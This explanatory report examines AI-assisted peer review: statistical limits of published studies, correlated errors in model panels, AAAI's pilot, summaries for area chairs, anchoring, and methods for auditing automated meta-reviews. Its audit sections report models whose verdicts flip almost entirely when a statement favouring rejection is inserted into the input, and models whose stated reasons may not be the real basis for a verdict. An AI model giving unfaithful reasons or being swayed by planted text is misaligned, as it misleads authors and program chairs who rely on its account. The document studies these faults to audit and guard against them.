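Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.204 to 0.224 for the coefficient. Their data can't support such precision. Each paper in a logistic regression contributes the most information when its chance of acceptance is 50%, and the comparison is sharpest when half the meta-reviews are flagged. In that ideal case, the standard error for *N* papers is

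1 / √(*N* × ¼ × ¼) = 4/√*N*

The two years together had at most 19,076 papers, so the standard error is at least 0.029 and the interval is at least as wide as 0.157 to 0.271. An interval as narrow as the published one would require more than 600,000 papers. Even counting each of the roughly 75,000 reviews as a separate case wouldn't make the interval that narrow.

The true interval is probably wider, because most papers' scores make the decision fairly predictable. If a paper's chance of acceptance times its chance of rejection averaged 0.08 instead of the ideal 0.25, the interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.31, and the odds would be between 1.12 and 1.37 times as high. Each area chair also handles several papers and is probably consistent about whether to use a model, which adds more uncertainty. The association is probably real, but the second digit of 1.24 is unreliable.

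### Eight models, fewer than three reviewers

We can infer little about the models of late 2026 from GPT-4o's strictness, and a conference could also use several models together. Bougie and Watanabe (2024) simulated a whole committee in *Generative Adversarial Reviews*. Three to six model-driven reviewers wrote reports, and a model-driven meta-reviewer used them to make a decision. However, a committee corrects its members' mistakes only if they make different ones.

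*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Kimi. It compared the models with the human record for 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision.

Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as humans' errors.

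A simplified calculation shows how correlation makes extra reviewers less useful. Suppose *n* reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

reviewers with unrelated errors. For eight reviewers to be worth only 2.4 to 3.0, *ρ* has to be between about 0.33 and 0.24. However many more such reviewers a conference added, the panel could never be worth more than 1/*ρ*, which is between 3.0 and 4.2. In reality, human reviewers' errors are also somewhat correlated, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a conference would gain little by buying a ninth or tenth model of the same kind.

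Wei and colleagues found that the models' shared errors also persisted through the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision, as the models' opinions moved together. In a human committee, a rebuttal might correct a misreading, or one reviewer might persuade another during the discussion. The researchers tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. No remedy made the models' judgements independent again while also improving the panel's scores. Wei and colleagues consider AI reviews useful for raising concerns but warn against letting a panel of models score papers through the whole process without a person involved.

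Even with all eight reviews combined, the models missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Human committees also miss a lot. Liu and colleagues analysed papers that two NeurIPS committees had reviewed and found that 81% of the points were each raised by only one reviewer. If the two committees raised equally many points, each must have missed at least two thirds of the other's points. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's comments on ICLR papers overlapped with human reviewers' points by 39.2% on average, about as much as two human reviewers overlapped with each other. The experiments may have counted matching points differently, and eight models can write far more comments than four people. Still, the missed weaknesses are weaker evidence against the models than their correlated errors are.

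### The paper that nine models accepted

The same team also had nine models act as area chairs. Newsroom America describes one paper that a conference had rejected. All nine models accepted it when given AI-written reviews, but most rejected it when given the original human reviews instead.

All nine models opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions with AI reviews and 5.8% with human reviews. If each model had opposed the conference on 30% of papers, independently of the others, all nine would have done so on only about one paper in 50,000. An organiser who treated nine identical verdicts as independent confirmations would therefore be far too confident.

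Some of these unanimous verdicts may have been right and the conference wrong. The models came closer to the conference's decisions when they read the human reviews, which is unsurprising because the human area chairs had based their decisions on those reviews. The experiment shows that a model-driven area chair's verdict depends heavily on who wrote the reviews, but it can't show which set of reviews led to better decisions.

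Human committees may face a similar problem. *Fighting Fire with Fire* points out that when several reviewers privately consult similar language models, their errors become correlated without the editor knowing. A sizeable share of reviews already shows signs of model text, so when three reviewers make the same complaint, the area chair may be reading one model's output three times. If she then asks a similar model to weigh the reviews, it may well accept that complaint.

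### What a match can prove

All these experiments treat past human decisions as the correct answers. Shah's *AI meets Peer Review* lists predicting past human scores as one existing way to evaluate AI reviewers. This method is easy to use because conferences have large records of old scores and decisions, but it measures agreement rather than validity.

Suppose area chairs make the right decision on 80% of papers. A model that was right about every paper would match them on only 80%, and the other 20% would count as its errors, whereas a model that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would match them perfectly.

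The NeurIPS experiments show that a high match may mean little at a selective conference. In 2021, the two human committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers, but rejecting every paper would have matched either committee about as often. The agreement between committees also isn't a proper ceiling for an automated meta-review, because the committees had different reviewers, whereas a meta-review model reads the same reviews as the area chair. To judge GPT-4o's 72.6% fairly, a conference would first need to measure how often a second area chair, given the same reviews, rebuttal and discussion, agrees with the first.

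Testing on old papers is also a problem because current models may have been trained on the decisions, or at least on text about how the published papers were received. Sharma and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly to avoid this. Wei and colleagues tested newer models on papers from 2021 to 2025, so some of the models' agreement with individual reviewers could come from memory. Testing on papers whose reviews are still secret, such as those in a conference's current round, would reduce this risk.

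Comparing a model's decisions with those of area chairs is still useful for finding problems, but high agreement can't show that the model is ready to decide. GPT-4o missed 63 acceptances, which was enough to show that a conference couldn't use its verdicts as they stood. An unexplained drop in agreement from one model version to the next would also deserve attention.

### Testing against something other than the decision

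Yue, Oh and colleagues argue in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that matching human verdicts is not enough to judge what AI reviewers can do. This is why their 45 scientists rated individual criticisms instead. CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) gives the results on its page about the experiment:

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance (0–2) | Criticisms with sufficient evidence |
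|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |

The models raised more significant points than the best human reviewer but were wrong more often. An area chair could use that information, which a single figure for matching verdicts would have hidden. The ratings also confirm the problem of shared opinions, as the three models repeated one another far more than humans did. Together, they covered most of the topics that human reviewers had criticised but only about half of the specific criticisms.

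Experts' time is limited, so other researchers plant errors in papers and count how many a model finds. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserts logical contradictions into conference papers, so each test has a known answer. Because a model could score well by complaining about everything, Zubeldia and colleagues give each system 45 copies with planted errors and 15 clean copies, which reveal false alarms, in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. For most kinds of planted error, a panel of three models from different companies judges whether a review found the error, so correlated errors could affect this test as well. For numerical errors, a program recalculates the figures.

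*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (2026) shows how differently current models can perform on such a test. Four models reviewed 200 articles published in 2026 in journals including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, but the rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% across models. When the researchers planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of them. The missed flaws are stronger evidence of poor reviewing than the harsh verdicts, because a published article may still need major revision, and another human reviewer might have asked for it too.

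Models can also be tested against later citations, which depend less on the review process than acceptance decisions do. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* combines the two to judge which of two papers is better, and the best system picked that paper 83.0% of the time. This measure still partly reflects the review process, because it includes acceptance decisions and because more people read, and can cite, a paper that a prominent conference has accepted.

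A conference that uses a model to reject papers also needs to look for good papers among the rejections. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 submissions and human experts accept 120 of them. These figures don't show how many of the other 800 are acceptable, but the overlap between the AI reviewers' nominations allows a first estimate. Among acceptable papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate, the first and second each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. The first reviewer therefore found 6 of the second's 36 papers, or one in six. If it did no better among the papers that the second missed, the 30 it found there imply at least another 150 that all three missed.

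The reviewers would then have found 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%. If they tend to recognise the same papers, as the models in Wei and colleagues' panel probably would, the true share found is lower. Experts could estimate it more directly by reading a random sample of 192 rejected papers, which would give the share of rejected papers that are acceptable to within about 5 percentage points. Checking only the 44 papers GPT-4o accepted would have made its judgement look perfect.

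These measures mostly test reviewing, but researchers could adapt planted errors to test meta-reviews. They could prepare two versions of a paper, one with a gap in a proof and one with a sound proof. In both cases, one of four reviews would report a gap, and researchers would check whether the model's verdict differs between them. A model that rejected both versions would be treating any reported error as real, and one that accepted both would be following the majority.

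## What happens when area chairs work from a machine-written summary or draft?

A conference that doesn't want a model to decide can still give the model's text to the area chair, and the effect then depends on how she uses it. Suppose she opens the invented paper on shrinking networks and finds a summary that begins with the gap in the proof. She might read the four reviews with that gap in mind, or skip them altogether. AAAI planned to give machine-written summaries to more than 2,000 people.

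### The AAAI-26 pilot

In May 2025, AAAI (2025) announced two uses of language models for its 2026 conference. A model would write an extra review of each paper in the first phase of reviewing. In the second phase, a model would summarise the reviewers' discussion for the senior program committee members, who write the meta-reviews. The conference had about 2,000 senior members and 500 area chairs, according to its opening slides (AAAI, 2026).

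AAAI told its reviewers that the summary would cover where the reviews, including the AI review, agreed and differed, and that only senior members and area chairs would see it. The senior members and area chairs were to base their recommendations on the summary, the reviews, the authors' replies and the discussion. The discussion ended on October 20, and meta-reviews were due on October 24. With so little time, some senior members would probably have read the summary instead of the discussion.

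*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 reviewed all 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the literature, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The finished review carried a clear label and gave no score or recommendation.

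At AAAI, human reviewers couldn't see the AI review until they had submitted their own, but senior members and area chairs could open it as soon as the system produced it. The AI review could therefore influence the first impressions of the people who would recommend a decision.

### What the survey measured

AAAI attached a voluntary questionnaire to every review, whether a person or the model had written it. Respondents rated statements about that review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 responses.

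| Respondents | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Reviewers | 1,305 | 879 |
| Senior program committee members | 117 | 433 |
| Area chairs | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 2,009 | 3,825 |

Of those who answered about an AI review, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% didn't. The AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine criteria, and their largest advantage was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. They scored worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. An area chair has to separate critical concerns from minor ones, so these weaknesses matter more to her than to an author looking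 for ways to improve a paper.

The comparison with human reviews is flawed because the headline figures pool all respondents, and authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, even though nobody preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also analyzed authors and committee members separately, and the differences between AI and human reviews were smaller among committee members.

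The survey's evidence is weakest on the people who write meta-reviews. Senior members and area chairs gave 129 responses about AI reviews, so at most about 5% of them took part. Among all committee respondents, 13.8% agreed that the AI review had changed their view of the paper and 55.6% disagreed. This is only mildly reassuring, because a text can influence people without their noticing.

### The missing summaries

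It is unclear whether anyone at AAAI-26 received a discussion summary. Biswas and colleagues don't mention the summaries in their account of the pilot or ask about them in their survey. The slides from the opening ceremony and *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference*, by the program chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), describe only the AI reviews. The survey results therefore aren't evidence that summaries help senior members write meta-reviews.

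One of the pilot's other tests does bear on summarising. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of published papers, one per copy, and checked whether the system's reviews caught them. The final reviews caught 63.9%, and reviews written from a single prompt caught 42.9%. But of the 154 errors concerning a paper's significance, the stage that looked for them caught 82 and the final reviews caught only 69, because the system dropped some when it condensed its own notes.

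A summary of four reviews could lose objections in the same way. But some of the omissions may have been sensible. Two people checked a sample of seven planted significance errors and agreed on only three that a reviewer should raise.

For its 2027 conference, AAAI again planned both AI reviews and discussion summaries for senior members, without ratings or recommendations from the model. Reviewers again see the AI review only after submitting their own. AAAI scheduled final decisions for November 30, 2026, so senior members may have just finished using the summaries. To learn whether the summaries changed any decisions, AAAI would need to compare senior members who had them with others who got them later or not at all.

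### What area chairs wanted in 2023

Arous and colleagues asked area chairs what they would do with such a summary. They emailed 540 people who had served as area chairs for ICLR and interviewed 27 of them in August and September 2023. Each interviewee saw drawings of four possible tools. One was a summary made of sentences copied from the reviews. It grouped the sentences to show where reviewers agreed and disagreed, and listed points raised by only one reviewer separately.

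Twelve of the 27 thought a faithful summary would be useful. They imagined reading it for a first impression, using it as a starting point for the meta-review, or checking it at the end for comments they had missed. Only the last use would let the area chair form a first judgement without being influenced by the summary.

Six interviewees worried that the tool would invent content or fail to convey how important each argument was. Copying the reviewers' sentences, as in the drawing, would reduce the risk of invention, but the tool could still choose sentences poorly. Interviewees also feared that the tool would become an "automatic AC" (area chair), and many thought it would make area chairs lazy. They believed that a meta-review should give authors feedback beyond what the reviews contain.

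The area chairs interviewed also worked in very different ways. Some spent about ten minutes on a paper, and others between 45 minutes and several hours. Fourteen drew on their seniority and contacts, and tended to read the papers and argue for promising ones. Others kept to the reviewers' consensus, and five were unsure whether they should overrule reviewers. When reviewers disagreed, 18 gave more weight to long, detailed and well-supported reviews, and five to the reviewers with the closest expertise.

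A summary would affect area chairs differently depending on how long they spend on each paper. One who spends ten minutes on each of 12 papers spends only two hours in total, so a summary can't save her much time, but it could easily replace the little reading she does. One who spends two hours per paper could save up to 24 hours and is more likely to notice a mistake in the summary. A conference that reported only the average time saved would miss this difference.

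Arous and colleagues published the interviews in 2026, and attitudes may have changed since 2023. Area chairs who have since used models for their own writing may have become more trusting, or more aware of how a fluent summary can mislead. The interviewees were also volunteers and AI experts, and they reacted to drawings instead of using a tool under a deadline.

Some of the help they wanted had nothing to do with judging papers. Twenty-two of the 27 said reviewers often stopped responding after submitting their reviews, and seven suggested automating reminders. That would save time with much less risk of influencing the decision.

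### Asking questions instead of reading a summary

In *Decision-Making with Deliberation*, Purkayastha, Dycke and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that answers an area chair's questions about the reviews and leaves her to choose what to look into. She might ask whether the other reviewers share Reviewer D's concern about the proof, and the chatbot would answer from the reviews. It isn't supposed to bring up new facts on its own. Purkayastha and colleagues chose this design partly because people tend to follow a recommendation they are shown.

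Training such an assistant requires example conversations, and real ones are rare. The researchers had 16, about four papers, in which junior scientists had played the assistant. They therefore used a language model to generate 3,064 conversations about papers in ORSum, each with exactly three reviews:

1. The model writes a conversation between an area chair and an assistant, based on the reviews.
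2. Separate programs score each message for how much of its wording comes from the reviews, whether the reviews support it, and how specific it is.
3. The model uses the scores to suggest improvements.
4. The model rewrites the conversation accordingly.

With Mixtral, the model that did best, the overlap in wording rose from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, as expected, because the rewriting aimed to raise this score. More convincingly, human raters gave the assistant's answers 3.58 out of 4 for how well they were grounded in the reviews after the rewriting, compared with 2.45 when conversations were generated in one step.

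Purkayastha and colleagues then trained three small models on these conversations and compared them with GPT-4o and Mixtral, which had no such training. Two doctoral students rated 60 answers from each model. The best small model, Flan-T5, scored 4.58 out of 5 for faithfulness to the reviews, and GPT-4o scored 3.24. All these models are now old, so the result doesn't show that a conference would need a specially trained model today.

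Finally, 15 doctoral students with reviewing experience wrote meta-reviews with and without the assistant, covering three papers each. Ten doctoral students from outside computer science, who had never reviewed a paper, did the same. For comparison, a model wrote meta-reviews by itself, using the simplest prompt from Hossain and colleagues. Senior doctoral students rated the results.

| Who wrote the meta-review | Average time | Relevance (1–4) | Coverage (1–4) | Matched the real decision |
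|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced students alone | 35 minutes | 3.42 | 3.21 | 70% |
| Experienced students with the assistant | 20 minutes | 3.87 | 3.76 | 62% |
| Model alone, compared with the experienced students | – | 3.55 | 3.40 | 65% |
| Inexperienced students alone | 80 minutes | 3.10 | 2.95 | 58% |
| Inexperienced students with the assistant | 35 minutes | 3.65 | 3.50 | 60% |
| Model alone, compared with the inexperienced students | – | 3.32 | 3.20 | 59% |

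The assistant helped both groups write more complete meta-reviews much faster. But the experienced students matched the conference's decision less often when they used it. Purkayastha and colleagues call the two rates comparable. With 45 papers, the difference is three or four decisions and could easily be chance. But the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so the assistant could also have seriously harmed the students' judgement.

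None of the participants was working as an area chair. The assistant had only the paper's title and reviews, so they couldn't have learned from it that the authors had filled the gap in the proof. Nobody in the study wrote a meta-review from a ready-made summary, so the results don't show that asking questions protects people's judgement better than reading a summary.

With this design, if the area chair doesn't ask about the theorem, the assistant may never mention the case that Reviewer D thinks is missing. The students' higher coverage scores suggest that they asked about most things, but an area chair with 12 papers and one evening might ask only a few questions.

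### Anchoring and over-reliance

An area chair *over-relies* on a summary if she accepts it without enough checking, including when it is wrong. She is *anchored* by the summary if reading it moves her judgment closer to its conclusions, which can happen even when she reads every review herself. Asking her to check the summary deals with over-reliance but may do little about anchoring.

A simple model shows which papers anchoring would affect most. Let *o* be the score that the area chair would give on her own, *s* the score that the summary suggests through its tone and order, and *w* the strength of its pull, between 0 and 1:

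final score = *o* + *w*(*s* − *o*)

Suppose she would give the invented paper a 4 on the six-point scale, the summary reads like a 2, and *w* is 0.3. She ends up at 3.4, just low enough to reject it. If she would have given the paper a 5, the same summary would lower her score only to 4.1, and she would still accept it. Anchoring therefore matters most for borderline papers, where area chairs also most want help. If all senior members read summaries from the same model, its tendencies would also push their decisions in the same direction.

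There is little direct evidence from peer review. In a randomised trial that Ryan Liu and colleagues published in 2023, 108 researchers reviewed a paper. Some scored a flawed version, then saw a corrected one and could revise their scores. Their revised scores didn't differ significantly from those of researchers who had seen only the corrected version. That is encouraging, but the trial tested reviewers' attachment to their own first scores, and a summary written by somebody else, or by a machine, might have a different effect.

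ICLR papers whose meta-reviews showed signs of model-written text were accepted at a slightly higher rate, but because the area chairs chose when to use a model, this doesn't establish whether using one affected their decisions.

Evidence on AI advice comes from other fields. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with suggestions from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the suggestion agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. Deciding first therefore made them more independent but no better at recognising good advice. It didn't make them slower.

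Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar measures on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants over-relied on the AI less when they had to decide first, wait for its suggestion or ask for it than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A conference that chose the tool its area chairs liked best could therefore end up with the one they over-rely on most.

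A large conference could test this on its own area chairs by randomly assigning half to see the summary before the reviews and half to see it after recording a provisional verdict. If about 30% of papers are accepted, the conference would need roughly 3,700 papers in each group to reliably detect a three-percentage-point difference in the acceptance rate, and more if decisions by the same area chair tend to be similar. To find out whether the summaries mislead area chairs, the organisers would also have to check the papers whose provisional and final verdicts differ.

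### Judging first

Arous and colleagues suggest withholding AI text until the area chair has formed an initial view. Some conferences already have rules like this. Area chairs at the 2027 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS) write an initial meta-review and must revise it after the authors' replies and the discussion. Every paper also gets an AI review that checks factual correctness, which area chairs consider during the discussion and revision. This differs from giving them an AI summary or a draft of their meta-review.

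ICLR requires reviewers and area chairs to write their initial self-report without AI. Its organisers can compare this with the final text and treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. The penalties may include rejecting all of the person's submissions. The rule discourages people from replacing their own opinion with a model's, but it could also make an area chair nervous about changing her mind for good reasons. If a rebuttal convinces her that a proof is complete, her final text should differ from her first one. Asking her to explain the change would be safer than treating it as suspicious.

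These rules apply to real area chairs, but neither conference has shown that they improve decisions. They also limit how much time a model can save, because area chairs have already read the reviews that a summary would let them skip. The best compromise may be to have a model summarise only the later discussion, which is often the longest part of the record. At NeurIPS, area chairs already read the reviews and list the critical concerns before the authors reply. A model could then report what happened to each concern, and the area chair would have chosen those concerns before seeing anything the model wrote.

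### Requiring edits

Some of the interviewed area chairs wanted the tool to make them edit the summary before they could submit it. This would prevent them from submitting it verbatim, but an area chair could change every sentence and still keep the summary's choice of concerns, their order and its omissions. If the conference measured how many words she had changed, she could ask another model to paraphrase the text.

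Leaving out the parts that require judgement would help more. The tool could list the disputed points but leave blanks for the decisive concern, the verdict and the reason for it. For the invented paper, the area chair would have to write for herself whether the authors had closed the gap in the proof and whether doubling the speed is worth a small loss of accuracy. This would take longer than approving a finished draft, but the authors most need those few sentences from her. The interviewees proposed compulsory editing, but the study didn't test it.

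### Letting reviewers check the summary

The interviewees also suggested that reviewers should check that the summary represents their views accurately. Reviewer D is better placed than anyone to notice that "the proof skips a case" has become "the proof could be clearer". One area chair wanted any automated judgement to appear early, so that as many people as possible could check it.

Reviewers can check how the summary presents their own views, but they are less likely to notice that it gives too much space to someone else's. They may also not respond, and an area chair with 12 papers and four reviewers on each would need 48 confirmations. The conference could reduce the work by showing each reviewer only the sentences attributed to them, with a button to report a mistake, but it shouldn't treat a lack of response as approval.

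AAAI's plan for 2026 ruled this check out, because reviewers weren't allowed to see the summary and senior members had only four days between the end of the discussion and their deadline. Arous and colleagues didn't try it on area chairs either.

They also suggest having the area chair write the meta-review herself, then using a tool to compare it with the reviews and point out what she has left out. For the invented paper, the tool might flag that she hasn't mentioned the older technique Reviewer D brought up. She might consider it irrelevant, or realise that she had forgotten it. The tool would save her little time, because she would still have to read and write everything. It could still influence her through which omissions it reported, but she would already have committed to a verdict and its reasons.

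## How can an automated meta-review be audited?

An audit is a check by someone other than the producer. Authors whose paper was rejected want to know whether the meta-review describes their reviews accurately and gives the real reasons for the decision. An auditor can partly answer this from the paper's own record. Program chairs also need to know how the system behaves across the conference. Detecting slightly harsher treatment of theory papers, for example, takes experiments and statistics on many papers, because no single meta-review would reveal it.

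### Tracing the claims in one meta-review

To trace a meta-review, the auditor splits it into separate claims and links each one to the passage it is based on. She marks any claim without a source, then marks any points in the reviews that the meta-review leaves out.

Suppose a model had written this about the invented paper on shrinking networks after the rebuttal:

1. Reviewer D noticed that the proof skipped a case, which the authors have now supplied.
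2. The authors also added the comparison that Reviewer C wanted, and their method is twice as fast as its strongest rival.
3. Two reviewers doubt that the method would work on larger collections of photographs.
4. Because of this doubt, I recommend rejection.

| Sentence | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D reported a gap in the proof | Review D |
| 1 | The authors filled the gap | Rebuttal to D |
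| 2 | C asked for a comparison with the strongest existing method | Review C |
| 2 | The method is twice as fast | Rebuttal to C, which adds that it is slightly less accurate |
| 3 | Two reviewers doubt that it would work on larger collections | None |
| 4 | This doubt justifies rejection | Depends on sentence 3 |

The unsupported claim is the only reason given for rejecting the paper. The model may have misstated Reviewer B's wish for experiments on language models. Whatever the cause, the authors could dispute the decision using only this table.

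A claim without a source isn't always invented. About a fifth of the words in the real meta-reviews from the RAMMER study had no source, probably because area chairs had added their own judgements. If an area chair edited the text, the auditor should ask them about any unsourced claim before calling it an error.

An auditor also has to judge which omissions matter. This meta-review leaves out Reviewer A's praise, B's request, the older technique D mentioned and the small loss of accuracy. The area chair had already dismissed B's request and the older technique as irrelevant. The loss of accuracy does count against the paper, and is a better argument than sentence 3. For a long thread, an auditor could rank omissions with a method adapted from *Beyond Imitation*, which maps a paper's claims and evidence as a network. The method rates a planted error as more serious the fewer steps it is from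 a main claim.

Models can do much of the tracing. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), GPT-6 Luna reads a review and lists each problem that needs its own fix, with a quotation copied from the review, a one-sentence paraphrase and a category. That procedure skips praise, but an audit of a meta-review would have to include it. Wang and colleagues tell their model to split a sentence that both praises and criticises into two opinions, and the same rule would suit sentences 1 and 2 above.

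A program can confirm that a quotation exists, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim. Models seem fairly consistent at a similar task. When Zubeldia and colleagues had three models decide whether reviews had caught known errors, all three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. The models could still agree on a wrong answer, so a person should check the claims the verdict depends on.

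Tracing can't catch errors in the record itself, such as a rebuttal that wrongly claims to have filled the gap.

### A stated reason may not be the real one

Suppose two reviewers really had doubted that the method would work on larger collections. Every claim in the meta-review would then have a source, but the model could still have based its verdict on the paper's mediocre scores and cited the doubt only to justify that verdict.

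In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how well a model's verdicts fit the rest of its reviews. They divided reviewing into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision, and scored each stage on papers from three collections. They ran the full set of tests on Qwen2.5-14B, a small and now old open model. The model wrote single reviews rather than meta-reviews, but a meta-review also has to connect criticism to a verdict.

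| What they measured | Result across the three collections |
|---|---|
| Quality of the suggestions, graded by a model (1–5) | 4.34–4.49 |
| Match between its critiques and the human reviewers' weaknesses (0–1) | 0.001–0.004 |
| Share of its own criticisms that a suggestion addressed | 48–50% |
| Support for the decision in its critique and suggestions, graded by a model (1–5) | 1.31–1.41 |

The near-zero match for critiques probably makes the model look worse than it was. Yuan and colleagues matched weaknesses by shared wording, so a correct criticism in different words could easily count as a miss. Together, the eight newer models in Wei and colleagues' panel covered more than half of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

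The low support for the decisions is harder to explain away. When the model decided from the paper alone, its accuracy was 30.7% on one collection and 39.0% on the ICLR papers. These and its other scores were what a model would get by accepting every paper. Giving it its own summary, critique and suggestions along with the paper barely changed the results. The model apparently accepted nearly every paper, regardless of the faults it had listed and the repairs it had suggested.

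Yuan and colleagues then added a statement favouring rejection to the critique, while still giving the model the paper. This reversed between 98.7% and 99.7% of its decisions, so an explicit statement favouring a verdict had far more effect than the faults the model had found itself. The researchers discovered this by changing the text and running the model again. Reading its reviews would not have revealed it, because the suggestions were good and followed sensibly from the critiques.

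### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor can test a meta-review system by changing one part of the input, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

| Change | What a sound system should do |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run with the same input | Nearly always return the same verdict |
| Put the reviews in another order | Keep its verdict |
| Reword a review without changing its content | Keep its verdict |
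| Remove one review | Change its verdict only if that review contained something important |
| Swap the author's institution | Keep its verdict |

The repeat run has to come first, because it shows how often the verdict changes when the input stays the same. Each model that Guo ran twice changed its verdict on one to five papers. If reordering the reviews changes 14 verdicts out of 200, but repeating the run with the same order changes 12, the order probably has little effect.

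**Order.** Four reviews can appear in 24 orders, but four runs, each starting with a different review, would directly test for the suspected bias towards the first one. In the closest published test, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) swapped two reviews that a model was comparing and found that their positions affected its preference. The researchers therefore decided against using such a model to train or evaluate their own system. A meta-reviewer doesn't choose between reviews, so the effect on its verdicts could be smaller.

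Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant tests in *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*. They gave GPT-4o the paper, reviews and rebuttal for each of 508 papers that ICLR accepted in 2024, and asked it for a decision and a score from 1 to 10. They then altered the paper, reviews or rebuttal.

Changing favourable recommendations to "strong reject" lowered the average score by 1.65 points when the prompt asked only for an overall score, by 0.58 points when the prompt followed ICLR's template, and by 0.01 points when the model also had to score each aspect separately. Conferences can therefore learn little about one prompt by auditing another, even with the same model.

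Most of the other changes moved the score in the wrong direction. Removing the authors' answers to major concerns raised it by 0.09 to 0.15 points, and adding false criticisms to the reviews raised it by 0.06 to 0.42. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, which had also written the altered passages, prefers its own writing. If so, part of each increase came from the rewriting. An auditor should compare the altered text with a version that the same model has rewritten without changing the meaning, to isolate the effect of the changed content.

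Guo used a rewrite of this kind to examine why models accept fewer papers when they rate critiques by the newest Claude Opus instead of the oldest. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the rater, the gap in acceptance rates fell from 35 percentage points to 24 when the rewrite removed evaluative language but kept every technical point, so about a third of the gap seems to have come from tone. A meta-review model could likewise penalise the invented paper because Reviewer D writes bluntly.

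Averages can hide the effects of rewording. If rewording raises the scores of 50 papers and lowers those of another 50 by the same amount, the average stays the same, but many verdicts may change. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) altered only papers' abstracts and found that papers with low initial scores were much more likely to gain points. An auditor should count changed verdicts in each direction and examine papers near the borderline separately.

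**Removing a review** is the best way to test a stated reason. If the meta-review gives the proof as the reason for rejecting the invented paper, removing Reviewer D's review should make acceptance more likely. If it doesn't, but removing Reviewer C's low score leads to acceptance, the proof probably wasn't the real reason. The test fails when two reviewers make the same objection, because removing one review leaves the objection in the other. The auditor then has to delete it from both.

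Published results conflict on whether institutional affiliation affects a model's assessment of a paper. Alharbi gave two open models the same papers with prestigious affiliations, obscure ones or none. Changing the affiliation shifted average scores by at most 0.06 points out of 10. But the obscure institutions were fictitious, and verdicts on individual papers can change even when average scores barely move.

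*Justice in Judgment* (2025) counted how often adding affiliations changed a model's decision, using a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate. With stronger affiliations, the model QwQ-32B accepted 21.4% of the papers it had rejected without any affiliation, and with weaker ones it accepted 17.5%. Most of these changes must therefore have come from chance or from adding any affiliation at all, and the difference due to prestige is about four percentage points. The difference was similar among papers the model had first accepted, where it rejected 3.2% with stronger affiliations and 7.9% with weaker ones.

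Hiding authors' names may not prevent this bias if the model recognises the paper. Given only titles, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author for 27 of 60 papers that ICLR 2026 had already decided on, and Guo found that all 27 names were correct. It recognised only 2 of 30 papers then under review for ICLR 2027, so the risk is mainly with resubmitted older papers.

### Checks across the conference

Program chairs should also compare acceptance rates across research fields and author groups. Huang and Zhou recommend these checks before any conference relies on an AI review system, although they didn't run them on their own system.

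Auditors can check whether the model is biased against a field by comparing its decisions with those of area chairs on the same papers. A low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove bias, because the papers in that field may be weaker. For example, if area chairs would accept 30% of theory papers and 28% of all others, while the model accepts 20% and 27%, the model is stricter by 10 points on theory and 1 point elsewhere, a gap of 9 points. With only 100 theory papers, however, each acceptance rate for theory has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. And if the area chairs are biased themselves, a model that copies their bias will show no gap.

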